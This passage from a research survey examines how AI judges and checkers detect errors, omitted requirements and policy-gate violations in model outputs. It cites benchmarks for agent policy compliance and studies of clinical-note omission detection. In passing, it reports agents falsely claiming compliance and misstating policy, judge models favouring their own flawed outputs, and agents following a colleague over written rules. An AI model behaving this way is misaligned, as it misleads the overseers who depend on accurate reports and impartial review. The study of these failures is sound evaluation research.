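$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(D_{XY} + D_{YX}) - (D_{XX} + D_{YY})\right] .$$

Each inner bracket includes each model once as reviewer and once as writer, so the effect of a generally sharper reviewer, or of a writer whose faults are easier to see, is the same in both brackets and cancels out. Researchers would calculate $E$ once for the general question and once for the specific one. They would also need long answers with many requirements, and sound drafts to measure false alarms.

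No published experiment appears to have done all this. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar design. Eight models ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions, and placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. The preference persisted with and without a list of criteria. But the criteria were broad, such as accuracy and completeness, and the models were ranking answers rather than finding faults in them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested each of two reviewer models with both a natural prompt and one that required explicit cross-checks, but the models were reviewing research manuscripts, not their own drafts.

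*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares two reviewers given the same general prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 then reviewed them without seeing the original request. On a measure that rewards finding the planted errors and penalizes reporting others, Claude scored 28.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

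Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. One review from each together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

Changing the reviewer made almost no difference for omissions. Claude found 19% of the missing functions and GPT-5.4 found 21%, even though GPT-5.4 also had the original request. For factual errors, the figures were 48% and 58%. These numbers are rough because Song matched findings to errors by location and keywords without checking the matches by hand. Many of Claude's reviews were in English while the planted errors were described in Korean, which may also have lowered its score.

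Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, asked the same model different questions. He gave fresh sessions of Claude Opus 47 software design documents in which he had planted defects. Some defects were decisions left out of the document, such as a decision to turn off disk writes during tests. Others were visible on the page, such as contradictions and wrong facts.

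| What the reviewer received | Missing decisions found | Visible defects found |
|---|---|---|
| The document and a general request | 62.9% | 84.4% |
| The document and a request naming the kinds of defect | 62.4% | 88.4% |
| The same request, plus the conversation behind the design | 94.8% | 87.5% |

Naming the kinds of defect in the request did not help the reviewer find missing decisions, though it may have helped slightly with visible defects. Farrag added the general request after seeing his main results and ran it about a week later with newer software, so the four-point difference is uncertain. Giving the reviewer the conversation, which recorded the actual decisions, made a large difference, even though the prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. This framing hardly affected the detection of visible defects. But the reviewer had not actually written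 the document, so the experiment only partly tests the effect of authorship.

Farrag also ran a five-stage review that gave separate roles to sessions of the same model. It found 53.9% of the missing decisions and 79.4% of the visible defects, and took five times as long as a single review.

A specific question can therefore name a kind of fault to look for, such as missing decisions, or specify what the answer or document should contain, as a RefineBench criterion or a recorded decision does. These two kinds of question have very different effects. A list of fault types may still be more useful on tasks like those in CL-bench, where the model can find the requirement by rereading the material. Farrag's reviewers could not do this because they did not have the conversation.

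Asking a model about one exact requirement doesn't remove its bias towards its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions that a program could also settle, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a given test. They compared how often each model wrongly passed its own failed outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

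Models' bias toward their own answers was mostly small on the writing rules and statistically significant for only two models. On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as an unrelated model's, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio is probably high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias on the writing rules but did not remove it, and models from different families can also share errors.

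## Procedures that look sound but break a gate condition

A gate condition allows a step only if certain circumstances hold when someone takes it. "Start the pumps" is a sensible order in a flood, and it reads just as well when the power grid is overloaded and the rules forbid it. A reviewer who checks the plan line by line has no reason to stop at that order, because finding the fault requires comparing it with a rule and a status report that may be pages apart.

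A model can fail such a gate in three ways. It may ignore the gate and start the pumps even though the report in its prompt shows an overload. It may misapply the gate, often at the boundary, for example by treating a load of exactly 90% as "below 90%". Or it may start the pumps without checking the report, on a day when the grid happens to have spare capacity. Skipping the check does no harm that day, and the result looks the same as if the model had checked.

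### A flood plan that starts a pump

Jin and colleagues reproduce a CL-bench task with a gate of this kind. The model acts as the lead agent in a city's flood response. Other agents report to it on the water, the infrastructure, public sentiment and the emergency crews, and it must issue orders for the next 30 minutes. Its instructions forbid any infrastructure command, such as starting a pump, while the infrastructure agent reports an overloaded grid. Two other rules require it to act when their conditions are met.

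| Gate or rule | Trigger | Evidence in the reports | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Safety Gate | Grid overload | Overload at substation S-4 | Issue no infrastructure command |
| Mandatory evacuation | Critical flood level and a panic alert | Zone E3 critical, with the gauge at 4.1 metres; panic alert for E3 | Order the evacuation at once |
| Escalation | Major event and depleted emergency resources | Critical flood in E3; dispatch reports depleted resources | Alert the national disaster agency |

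The published draft obeyed the Grid Safety Gate. It contained no pump command and gave the overload as the reason. The plan below is an invented one that breaks the gate:

1. Order the evacuation of zone E3 and open its shelters.
2. Start the pumps in E3 to slow the rise at the levee.
3. Check the grid report for substation S-4.
4. Send the national disaster agency a high-priority alert.

The plan starts the pumps in step 2, when the rules forbid it, and checks the grid too late to stop them. This is easy to miss because a competent flood commander might order any of these steps. Moving the grid check to step 2 would make the plan look more careful, but the plan would still break the rules unless the result of the check cancelled the pump order.

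In the real case, the model's first answer failed 6 of the 33 requirements, including one that the agent take in the reports, evaluate them, pass a decision gate and only then send out commands. A second draft, written after a reminder to reread the instructions, met this requirement. The judge grades only the written answer, so a model that checked everything silently before listing its commands could fail, as could one that never checked.

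Because CL-bench classifies this task as domain knowledge, ContextGuard ran its format checker on the draft instead of its procedure checker. The format checker flagged the order of the draft's sections.

### Guards, states and the record

Because permission depends on the state at each point, a check has to follow the sequence. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the actions in order and $s_{k-1}$ the state just before action $a_k$. The guard $g_k$ equals 1 in states where the rules permit $a_k$, and 0 in all others. A procedure is sound if every gated action $a_k$ satisfies

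$$g_k(s_{k-1}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a_j \text{ tests } g_k \text{ with result } 1 \text{ for some } j<k .$$

Nothing that happens between the test and the action may change the facts the test relied on, because the test result would then be out of date.

In step 2 of the invented plan, the guard is "the grid is not overloaded". The grid is overloaded, so the guard equals 0 and the plan fails whatever the record contains. The record also lacks an earlier test. If the grid had spare capacity, the guard would equal 1 and the pumps would run safely, but the plan would still fail because nobody had tested the gate first. When someone tests but misjudges the boundary, the record shows a test result of 1 although the guard is 0.

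Sometimes every step passes its own check while the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes four forms of this problem, including what it calls a cumulative sum violation. Suppose a manager must approve refunds over $100, and an agent pays five refunds of $90 to the same customer. If the policy is meant to cap what one customer can receive without approval, the gate has to check the running total as well as the latest payment. The paper proposes moving a gate, adding one, or giving an existing gate more information, depending on where the guarded quantity changes.

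### Reading the draft or reading the log

ContextGuard's procedure checker reads the conversation and the draft, and is prompted to disregard general writing quality. It covers step order, hand-offs, gates, timing, logging, safety, dependencies between steps, threshold conditions, and rules on when to refuse or escalate. Like the format checker, it returns which requirements the draft satisfies and which it violates. On the invented flood plan, it would have everything it needs, because the overload report and the pump order are both in the text. It would have less evidence if the plan claimed that someone had checked the grid, since the draft could include that claim even if it were false.

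A program that reads an action log checks what happened by comparing the name and details of each command, and the current contents of the database, with a coded rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses a prompted checker to supervise customer-service agents, describes a case in which an agent claimed that a gift card had a $200 balance and would cover a $192 fare difference. The checker accepted the claim, but the booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. A program would have avoided this error by looking up the balance.

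Some rules cannot be written as code. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turned customer-service policies for shops, airlines and telephone companies into 45 coded rules covering 43 tools, but only for the part of each policy that software can enforce when an agent uses a tool. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a harder case, a "Team Reference Sheet" that was really a headcount-planning document restricted to managers and human resources staff. Nothing the agent could see showed the restriction, so a checker limited to the same material would also miss it, whether it was a prompt or a program.

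### Five minutes against less than five

Jin and colleagues also publish a case in which the model misjudged a boundary. A user's coconut pie had cracked while guests were waiting for dessert, and the user asked for a no-bake peanut butter pie with less than 5 minutes of preparation. The assistant's standing instructions ruled out peanuts and dairy and required a product from a particular shop. After the reminder to reread its instructions, the model offered a sunflower seed pie listed as "Prep 5 min; Chill 1 hr", although the user had asked for less than 5 minutes of preparation, not exactly 5.

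The draft treated a time of five as meeting a limit of less than five. ContextGuard's general audit, in which the model reviews the whole draft, flagged this as a boundary error. But the audit also listed the time limit among the facts the draft had used correctly, so the revision prompt included the limit both as something to fix and as something to protect.

The procedure checker seems to have missed the error, although its instructions mention timing and thresholds. The published excerpt of its output lists only satisfied items. All seven faults passed to the revision came from the general audit, so the checker apparently reported none. This is a single case, but it counts against the idea that a specialist will catch what a general review overlooks. Across the whole benchmark, ContextGuard lowered the failure rate on procedural requirements only from 24.65% to 24.39%.

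The revised recipe was for a strawberry jam pie that took 3 minutes to prepare and was to be served immediately. It met all 15 requirements, but these covered the limits on the recipe more thoroughly than the quality of the pie. The filling was two tablespoons of jam whisked with a quarter cup each of powdered sugar and almond milk, which would give six people a thin, runny layer.

### Following a manual of thousands of rules

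In the pie case, the limit was in the user's own message. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on work where the rules fill hundreds or thousands of pages and each decision affects which rules apply next.

In one set of tasks, the model must assign the exact set of diagnosis codes to each of 1,000 hospital discharge summaries. The coding manual has 120 pages of guidelines, a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes. For a patient admitted for chemotherapy, the guidelines require a code for the chemotherapy visit before the code for the cancer. They also exclude old conditions that the notes merely mention. In the other set, the model must calculate the offence level, a number that helps determine the recommended sentence, for each of 200 federal criminal cases. To do this, it must find the right guideline for each charge, make adjustments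 and combine the charges.

| How GPT-5 used the manuals | Medical coding, exact | Sentencing, exact | Sentencing, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 1% | 7.5% | 2.87 levels |
| Repeated searches | 1% | 11% | 2.80 levels |
| Browsing with purpose-built tools | 1% | 15.5% | 3.04 levels |
| Separate workers for each stage | 0.7% | 14.5% | 2.34 levels |

The arrangement with separate workers included a coding audit at the end of the medical tasks and a check of the final calculation in the sentencing tasks. Neither specialist check raised the rate of exact answers above that of a single agent with the same tools. The sentencing comparison is unfair to the workers because a content filter cut off 35 of their 200 cases. They gave exact answers in about 18% of the remaining cases.

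Most of the medical failures were far from correct. Cases had nearly 13 correct codes on average, and no method found more than 37% of them. Disagreement among the hospital coders who supplied the reference answers may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not much. The reference answers for sentencing come from levels proposed in court memoranda, and human reviewers checked these levels against the case documents.

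Soni and colleagues then labelled 50 failed runs of the browsing agent, 25 from each field, by the first point at which the run visibly went wrong. They classed 38 as global inconsistency, 7 as incomplete execution and 5 as missing required elements. In medical coding, global inconsistency usually meant that the model chose the wrong index entry or family of codes early and then reasoned coherently from it. In sentencing, it meant that the model started from the wrong guideline or combined charges without checking the case as a whole.

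These runs show that steps can fit together and still lead to a wrong result. They don't show how often models break gates, because choosing the wrong index entry is a different fault from taking a forbidden step. All 5 runs with missing elements came from sentencing, where the model left out a mandatory reduction or made a mistake on a late requirement. A checklist of required adjustments might catch those errors, but it would do little for a calculation that started from the wrong guideline.

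### Scoring the procedure as well as the outcome

A score based only on the final answer can't detect a skipped check when the agent guessed correctly whether the gate condition was met. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark later renamed SOPBench, addressed this by running two versions of the same simulated office, one in which code enforced the rules and one in which the agent had them only as written instructions.

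The agent passed a task only if it broke no rules, left the database in the state the coded version would have produced, and made every required check before acting. For instance, before booking a driving test, it had to verify that the customer was at least 16 and had passed the knowledge test. An agent that booked without looking up either fact failed, even if the customer qualified.

GPT-4o passed 69.08% of the 663 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49.17%. The most common error was failing to follow the required routine, ahead of wrong decisions about whether an action was allowed. These models are now well out of date, and even then OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 91.54% of the healthcare tasks, compared with 73.85% for GPT-4o.

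Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for hidden violations in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent can read and change a company's database. They counted a completed task as a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data and actions truthfully, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed this stricter test, depending on the model and setting. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%.

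Only some of these violations involve gates. Among GPT-5's violations in apparently successful airline conversations, 35.1% were actions that broke the policy and 29.7% were false statements about the policy. GPT-5 was also the judge. Human reviewers checked all 131 airline conversations it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of its verdicts, but their review couldn't reveal violations in conversations it had passed. GPT-5's measured violation rate may be too low, since it readily approved its own failures in the coding tests by Pombal and colleagues.

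*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Programs do all the grading. Each task uses a different version of its handbook, with altered limits and approval rules, so a model can't rely on a policy it has seen before. Of the 824 requirements, 28.2% check that the agent did not do something forbidden. In one task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar of 283 events, and it fails unless the final count is 286.

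The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of attempts. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the scores of the leading models. Some agents ignored a gate by carrying out a required check and then acting against its result. Others followed a colleague's plausible request instead of the handbook, as a flood agent might have done when the city manager asked it to delay evacuation. Agents also said they had complied when they had not, so their reports are poor evidence that a check took place.

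Even with exact counts, the HANDBOOK.md programs inspect only what an agent leaves in files, messages and calendars. They can catch a forbidden email, but not a permitted one that the agent sent without checking. Some recent benchmarks don't score procedure. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), released in November, asks models to build an airline reservations agent. A judge model records whether the agent followed the policy, but the score depends only on the final database and on whether the customer received the required facts.

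### Gates that stop an action before it happens

A gate can also run while the agent works. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four small programs written for the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Whenever the agent tried to change the database, a program compared the proposed change with the current records and either allowed it or rejected it with a reason. Three of the programs covered cancellations, baggage and passenger numbers, respectively. The fourth directly tested for an unchecked gate by blocking any change to a record that the agent hadn't read during the session.

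The airline's booking tools carry out any correctly written command, even one that the policy forbids. Of GPT-4o mini's failures, 78% left the database wrong without producing an error message, so nothing prompted the model to check its work again.

With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated and the true gain could be close to zero. The gates added little in a retail setting where the tools already blocked forbidden changes.

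Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which intervened 161 times and was right every time. Another of the four gates was right in only 5% of its interventions. Even a correct block does not complete the customer's task, and GPT-4o mini still succeeded on only 33.1% of the airline tasks where a gate intervened, up from 13.8%.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared coded and prompted checks on the same 50 airline tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. About half of the tasks call for a refusal, and the rest for a permitted change.

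| Check | Forbidden requests | Permitted changes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| Program that checks each change | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompted model that checks each change | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| Prompted model that follows the whole workflow | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

*Share of tasks completed correctly, averaged over four attempts.*

The program prevented most forbidden changes, but the agent completed only half as many permitted ones. This could have happened because the program blocked valid requests by mistake or because the agent gave up after a justified block. Reddy and colleagues tested different programs with different agents, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that coded checks won't always raise the success rate.

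A check that runs only when the agent tries to change something also comes too late for many procedures. In the telecom tasks, 54.0% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with 4.7% in the airline tasks. An agent that helps a customer fix a phone may have to diagnose a fault, give an instruction and confirm the effect without changing any company record. Prompted checks on each change raised telecom success only from 38.4% to 40.6%. The workflow checker reached 86.6%. It tracked the customer's place in a map of the required steps and showed the agent the missing step before each reply.

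Kang and colleagues also tested which parts of this checker mattered by removing some of them. They used 40 of the telecom tasks and counted a task as solved only if GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts. The agent solved 10 tasks unaided and 13 with the map in its own prompt but no separate checker. A separate checker, also GPT-5.4, raised the total to 14 with only the ordinary policy text and to 27 with the map. In retail, putting the map in the agent's own prompt lowered success from 57.5% to 35.0%.

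## Correct trends with a required comparison left out

Suppose a field trial measures crop yields at three doses of fertiliser on two soils. A model is given the yields and must report the trend in each soil and compare the soils at each dose.

| Fertiliser dose | Yield on sand | Yield on clay | Clay minus sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

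*Yields in tonnes per hectare. The model has to work out the last column itself.*

The model answers, "Yield rises with dose in both soils." A reviewer who checks this against the data finds that yields do rise on sand and on clay, and the answer contains no other claim to check. A reviewer can question the flood plan's order to start the pumps during a grid overload because the order is written in the plan, but the missing contrasts appear nowhere in the answer.

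An answer that says only that yield rises in both soils leaves out the most useful result, which is how much more it rises on sand. Going from no fertiliser to a dose of 100 adds 1.1 tonnes on sand but only 0.4 on clay. The second half of that dose adds 0.5 tonnes on sand and 0.1 on clay, so a farmer on clay might well skip it.

### Listing what the answer needs

Let $S$ be the set of statements in an answer and $R$ the set of items the task requires. An error of commission is a false or forbidden statement in $S$. An omission is an item in $R$ that nothing in $S$ covers. A reviewer can look for commissions by going through the answer one statement at a time, but has to work out $R$ before looking for omissions. Two standard measures separate the two kinds of fault:

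$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S\cap R|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S\cap R|}{|R|}.$$

If the answer about yields counts as one statement for each soil, its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/5. Checking the two statements more carefully would not raise the recall. Writing out the five required items as closed checks exposes the gap at once:

1. Does the answer give the trend on sand? Yes.
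2. Does it give the trend on clay? Yes.
3. Does it give the contrast between the soils at dose 0? No.
4. Does it give the contrast at dose 50? No.
5. Does it give the contrast at dose 100? No.

The wording of the checks matters too. Someone who reads the last three checks leniently might accept "Clay yields more than sand at every dose", even though it omits that clay's lead shrinks from 1.0 tonne to 0.3. A check that requires the size of each contrast would catch this.

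ContextGuard handles tasks of this kind by adding criteria to its general audit. Jin and colleagues tell the model to pay special attention to:

- whether the numbers are correct
- whether the units are consistent
- whether the comparisons are complete
- whether the answer interprets the trends correctly
- whether it covers every condition the task asks about
- whether the data support each claim
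- whether the answer generalises beyond the data

The model also labels each suspected fault as numeric, comparison, coverage, unit, trend or evidence where it can. For the yield answer, the criterion on comparisons should lead the model to look for contrasts between the soils, and the criterion on conditions should lead it to look at all three doses. The model still has to work out the five items from the task.

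With the full ContextGuard system, Qwen3.5-4B solved 27 of CL-bench's 199 empirical tasks, compared with 19 unaided and 18 after a round of Self-Refine. Four of the eight extra tasks came from the 45 that use experimental data. The system also changes how the model drafts and revises, so these criteria may explain little of the gain. Jin and colleagues do not count missing comparisons separately. In the closest group they analyze, requirements about calculation, verification and standards, the failure rate fell from 31.92% to 29.71% with ContextGuard.

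### Finding deleted text

Models can struggle to find an omission even when given the complete text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Three of the models also had to find lines inserted into poems and code, and they scored at least 86.2%.

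Fu and colleagues suspect that the transformer's attention mechanism is the cause. At each position, the model forms a query and compares it with a key for every token it can attend to. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so there is no key for a query to match. When they put a "missing line" marker at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

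The marker is not conclusive evidence, because it would make the task easier for any reader. The deleted lines also still have keys in the original document. A model could search the copy for each original line in turn, and a simple program that did this would solve the task perfectly. Reasoning models may have tried something similar, since their reasoning averaged nearly three times the length of the document. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

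Reviewers usually have no complete answer to compare with. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. Some keys contained a planted wrong entry and others lacked a correct one. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 points for wrong entries and 9 points for missing ones, a rate not clearly different from zero. A reviewer can test a wrong entry by asking whether it belongs, but has to think of a missing entry before testing it.

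### Missing facts in clinical notes

The fullest study of omissions comes from medicine, where AI scribe software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. As a common safeguard, a second model, called a judge, reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether these judges detect missing facts.

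The researchers could not use clinicians' notes as the answer key, because all 98 notes they audited differed materially from the transcript. Instead, they had models list the facts in each transcript, audit the list and repair the note to match it. They then made copies of these clean notes, each with one planted fault. The main test used 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 clean notes.

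The eight basic judges combined three choices. A judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. Fox and colleagues asked it once or eight times. For each design, they measured how often the flawed note scored below its clean version. If $f_i$ and $c_i$ are the two scores for pair $i$, the measure over $N$ pairs is

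$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[f_i<c_i]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[f_i=c_i]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A judge that guesses scores 0.5.

The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, because they depend on comparing each note with a clean version, which a hospital doesn't have. On single notes, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of clean ones.

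### Attempts to improve the general judge

Three changes each helped slightly on omissions: asking about completeness, using a score, and taking eight votes. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.63.

Rewording the instructions to name the kind of fault improved detection in one case. The judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in its product was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1% throughout, above the 10% that Fox and colleagues treat as the limit for practical use.

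They also tried GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a model rewrite it based on its mistakes, and keeps rewrites that score better. The best prompt for the general judge improved its paired score by only 0.004 on consultations that GEPA had not used. A prompt for checking individual facts gained 0.052 on the consultations used to select it but lost 0.023 on new ones.

An earlier GEPA run had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. At first, the judge using this prompt barely distinguished the two kinds of note, flagging 23.0% of notes with an omission and 21.9% of clean notes. All the judges had been running without any reasoning before the answer, so this judge could not list the facts first. Fox and colleagues later ran the same prompt with reasoning turned on, and it became the best detector in the study.

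### Checking each fact in turn

Fox and colleagues also built a pipeline in which one model call lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, so the note can't influence the list. Another call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. The pipeline then checks whether each fact is in the note, and flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

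| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best general judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Generated checklist | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Pipeline that checks each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Evolved prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The evolved prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline and costs about a tenth as much per note, but it returns only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, which is more useful to a person or model repairing the note. Both methods miss most of the flawed notes.

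The generated checklist's results show that the choice of list matters. A model wrote about 25 items for each consultation and answered them one by one, which gave a paired score of 0.647 on omissions, barely better than the best general judge. The checklist flagged half of the clean notes, and it detected only 16.0% of omissions when the threshold was set to keep false alarms within 10%. A cruder method that extracted about 62 facts per consultation reached a paired score of 0.817. But it flagged a note if any fact was not fully covered, and since no normal note contains everything said in a consultation, it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

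The rule for turning the results into a decision therefore matters as much as the list. The pipeline checks about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact hardly changes a note's average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In a test on 47 consultations held out from the GEPA searches, a threshold on each note's average caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

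Fox and colleagues used these consultations to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the individual checks. An ordinary judge that gave one overall score had a paired score of 0.570 on omissions. It scored 0.634 with the pipeline's list of facts in its prompt. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a verdict on each fact in a similar list, scored 0.786. The list therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gain and the separate verdicts for the rest. This split is approximate because the judge with the list ran only once, and the ordinary judge's own runs ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. On RefineBench, by contrast, most of Gemini's improvement came from seeing the checklist, though some of the checklist items were also hints.

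### How much reasoning explains

A judge that checks facts one by one uses more computation than a judge that gives a quick score, which might explain its advantage. Setting reasoning to high raised the ordinary judge's paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 and the evolved prompt's from 0.546 to 0.669, but made no clear difference to a careful handwritten prompt with eight worked examples. An ordinary judge with both the list of facts and high reasoning reached 0.699, still below the simpler pipeline's 0.786.

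Reasoning therefore explains part of the pipeline's advantage, and perhaps most of the evolved prompt's advantage. With reasoning on, the ordinary prompt and the evolved one had almost the same paired score. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary prompt also works on single notes, so the instruction to list facts may have added little.

Results from a second model also weaken the case for specialist checks. Most of the results come from one GPT model. When Fox and colleagues gave a general prompt to a Gemini model, it flagged between 19.1% and 20.5% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of clean notes, close to the pipeline's results with the GPT model. Gemini still did far better on added or altered content than on omissions. The pipeline kept a smaller advantage on Gemini, 22.1% against 16.5% on the consultations set aside, with equal false alarms. This Gemini model cannot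 run without reasoning, so its better result may reflect the reasoning or the model itself.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method can reliably find an omission when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might leave an examination finding out of the examination section but mention it when explaining the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind in the test. The evolved prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

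It is debatable whether such a note is deficient, because the information is still there. But in 55 of the 61 notes of this kind that Fox and colleagues made, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only in the examination section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would turn the problem into one of misplaced information, but they have not tested this. Comparisons raise the same question, because an answer that reproduces the full table of yields lets readers work out the contrasts but doesn't state them.

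### How far the clinical results can be trusted

Physicians may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) found that doctors caught omissions and objective errors about equally often, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues cite this result but ran no comparison with doctors. Biro's study used a different task, so the two sets of detection rates are not directly comparable. Doctors also missed most of the faults, so they would not necessarily find more omissions than the best automated methods.

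Both the pipeline and the process Fox and colleagues used to build their benchmark start by listing facts from the transcript, which could give the pipeline an unfair advantage. However, the cruder method with about 62 facts used separate prompts and a different model to extract facts, and it did about as well on paired scores. One of the authors, a physician, also reviewed ten cases in which the pipeline and the best general judge disagreed, without knowing which method had reached which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. Independent clinicians have not yet repeated this review, and the authors work for a company that sells evaluation tools.

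Thresholds set on the constructed notes did not carry over to real ones. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found no fault. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of these two groups, respectively. With a new threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed.

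### From missing facts to missing comparisons

Fox and colleagues tested missing facts, so applying their results to missing comparisons is an inference. Neither kind of omission leaves a statement to check. But a model can copy a missing clinical fact from the transcript, while it has to calculate the contrast of 0.7 tonnes at dose 50 from the yield data. A model that listed the facts in the data would list six yields, and an answer could include all six without comparing any of them.

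Listing every possible comparison would not work well either. Six yields form 15 pairs ($n$ values form $n(n-1)/2$), but the task requires only three of the 15, so the checker has to build its list from the request as well as the data.

In another respect, the yield task is easier than the clinical one. "Compare the soils at each dose" is a short rule that expands into exactly three items, whereas judging which parts of a consultation belong in a note takes medical knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that models without reasoning were much worse at listing all the members of a set than at judging whether a given item belonged. When a short rule defined the set, reasoning reduced the gap between GPT-5.1's F1 scores for listing and judging from 0.259 to 0.008. A current model should therefore be able to list comparisons that a task states this plainly. It will have more trouble when the requirement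 comes from a field's standards and the task doesn't mention it.

### Reviewing papers for missing comparisons

Research papers are a more direct test because they often need comparisons that no one has explicitly requested. A paper on a new method should usually compare it with established methods, called baselines. It should also include ablations, which remove or change one part of the method to show how much that part contributes.

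Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, planted flaws in papers on language technology. They removed baselines in 62 of their 1,000 examples and ablations in another 62. One paper originally compared an emotion-recognition system with several earlier ones. The altered version still claimed improvements of 1.99% and 1.85% on two datasets, but no longer reported any of the systems it had improved on.

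The models had to name up to three limitations in a given area, such as experimental design. GPT-4o found the planted flaw in 52.0% of cases, and in 64.2% when it could also consult related papers. Human experts found 86.0%. These figures average over 11 kinds of flaw, most of which are not missing comparisons, and GPT-4o is an old model. Every paper had a flaw in the area the model examined, so the test also doesn't measure how often a model would report a baseline as missing when the paper included it.

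It makes sense that related papers help reviewers find missing baselines. A reviewer can notice that a paper compares its method with nothing, but needs to know the field to notice that it left out the strongest competitor.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) uses real omissions from 350 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had asked for missing ablations. In a sample of 50 papers, the submitting authors had accepted the suggested ablations for 41, so most of the requests were reasonable. Each model read the full paper and proposed two missing ablations.

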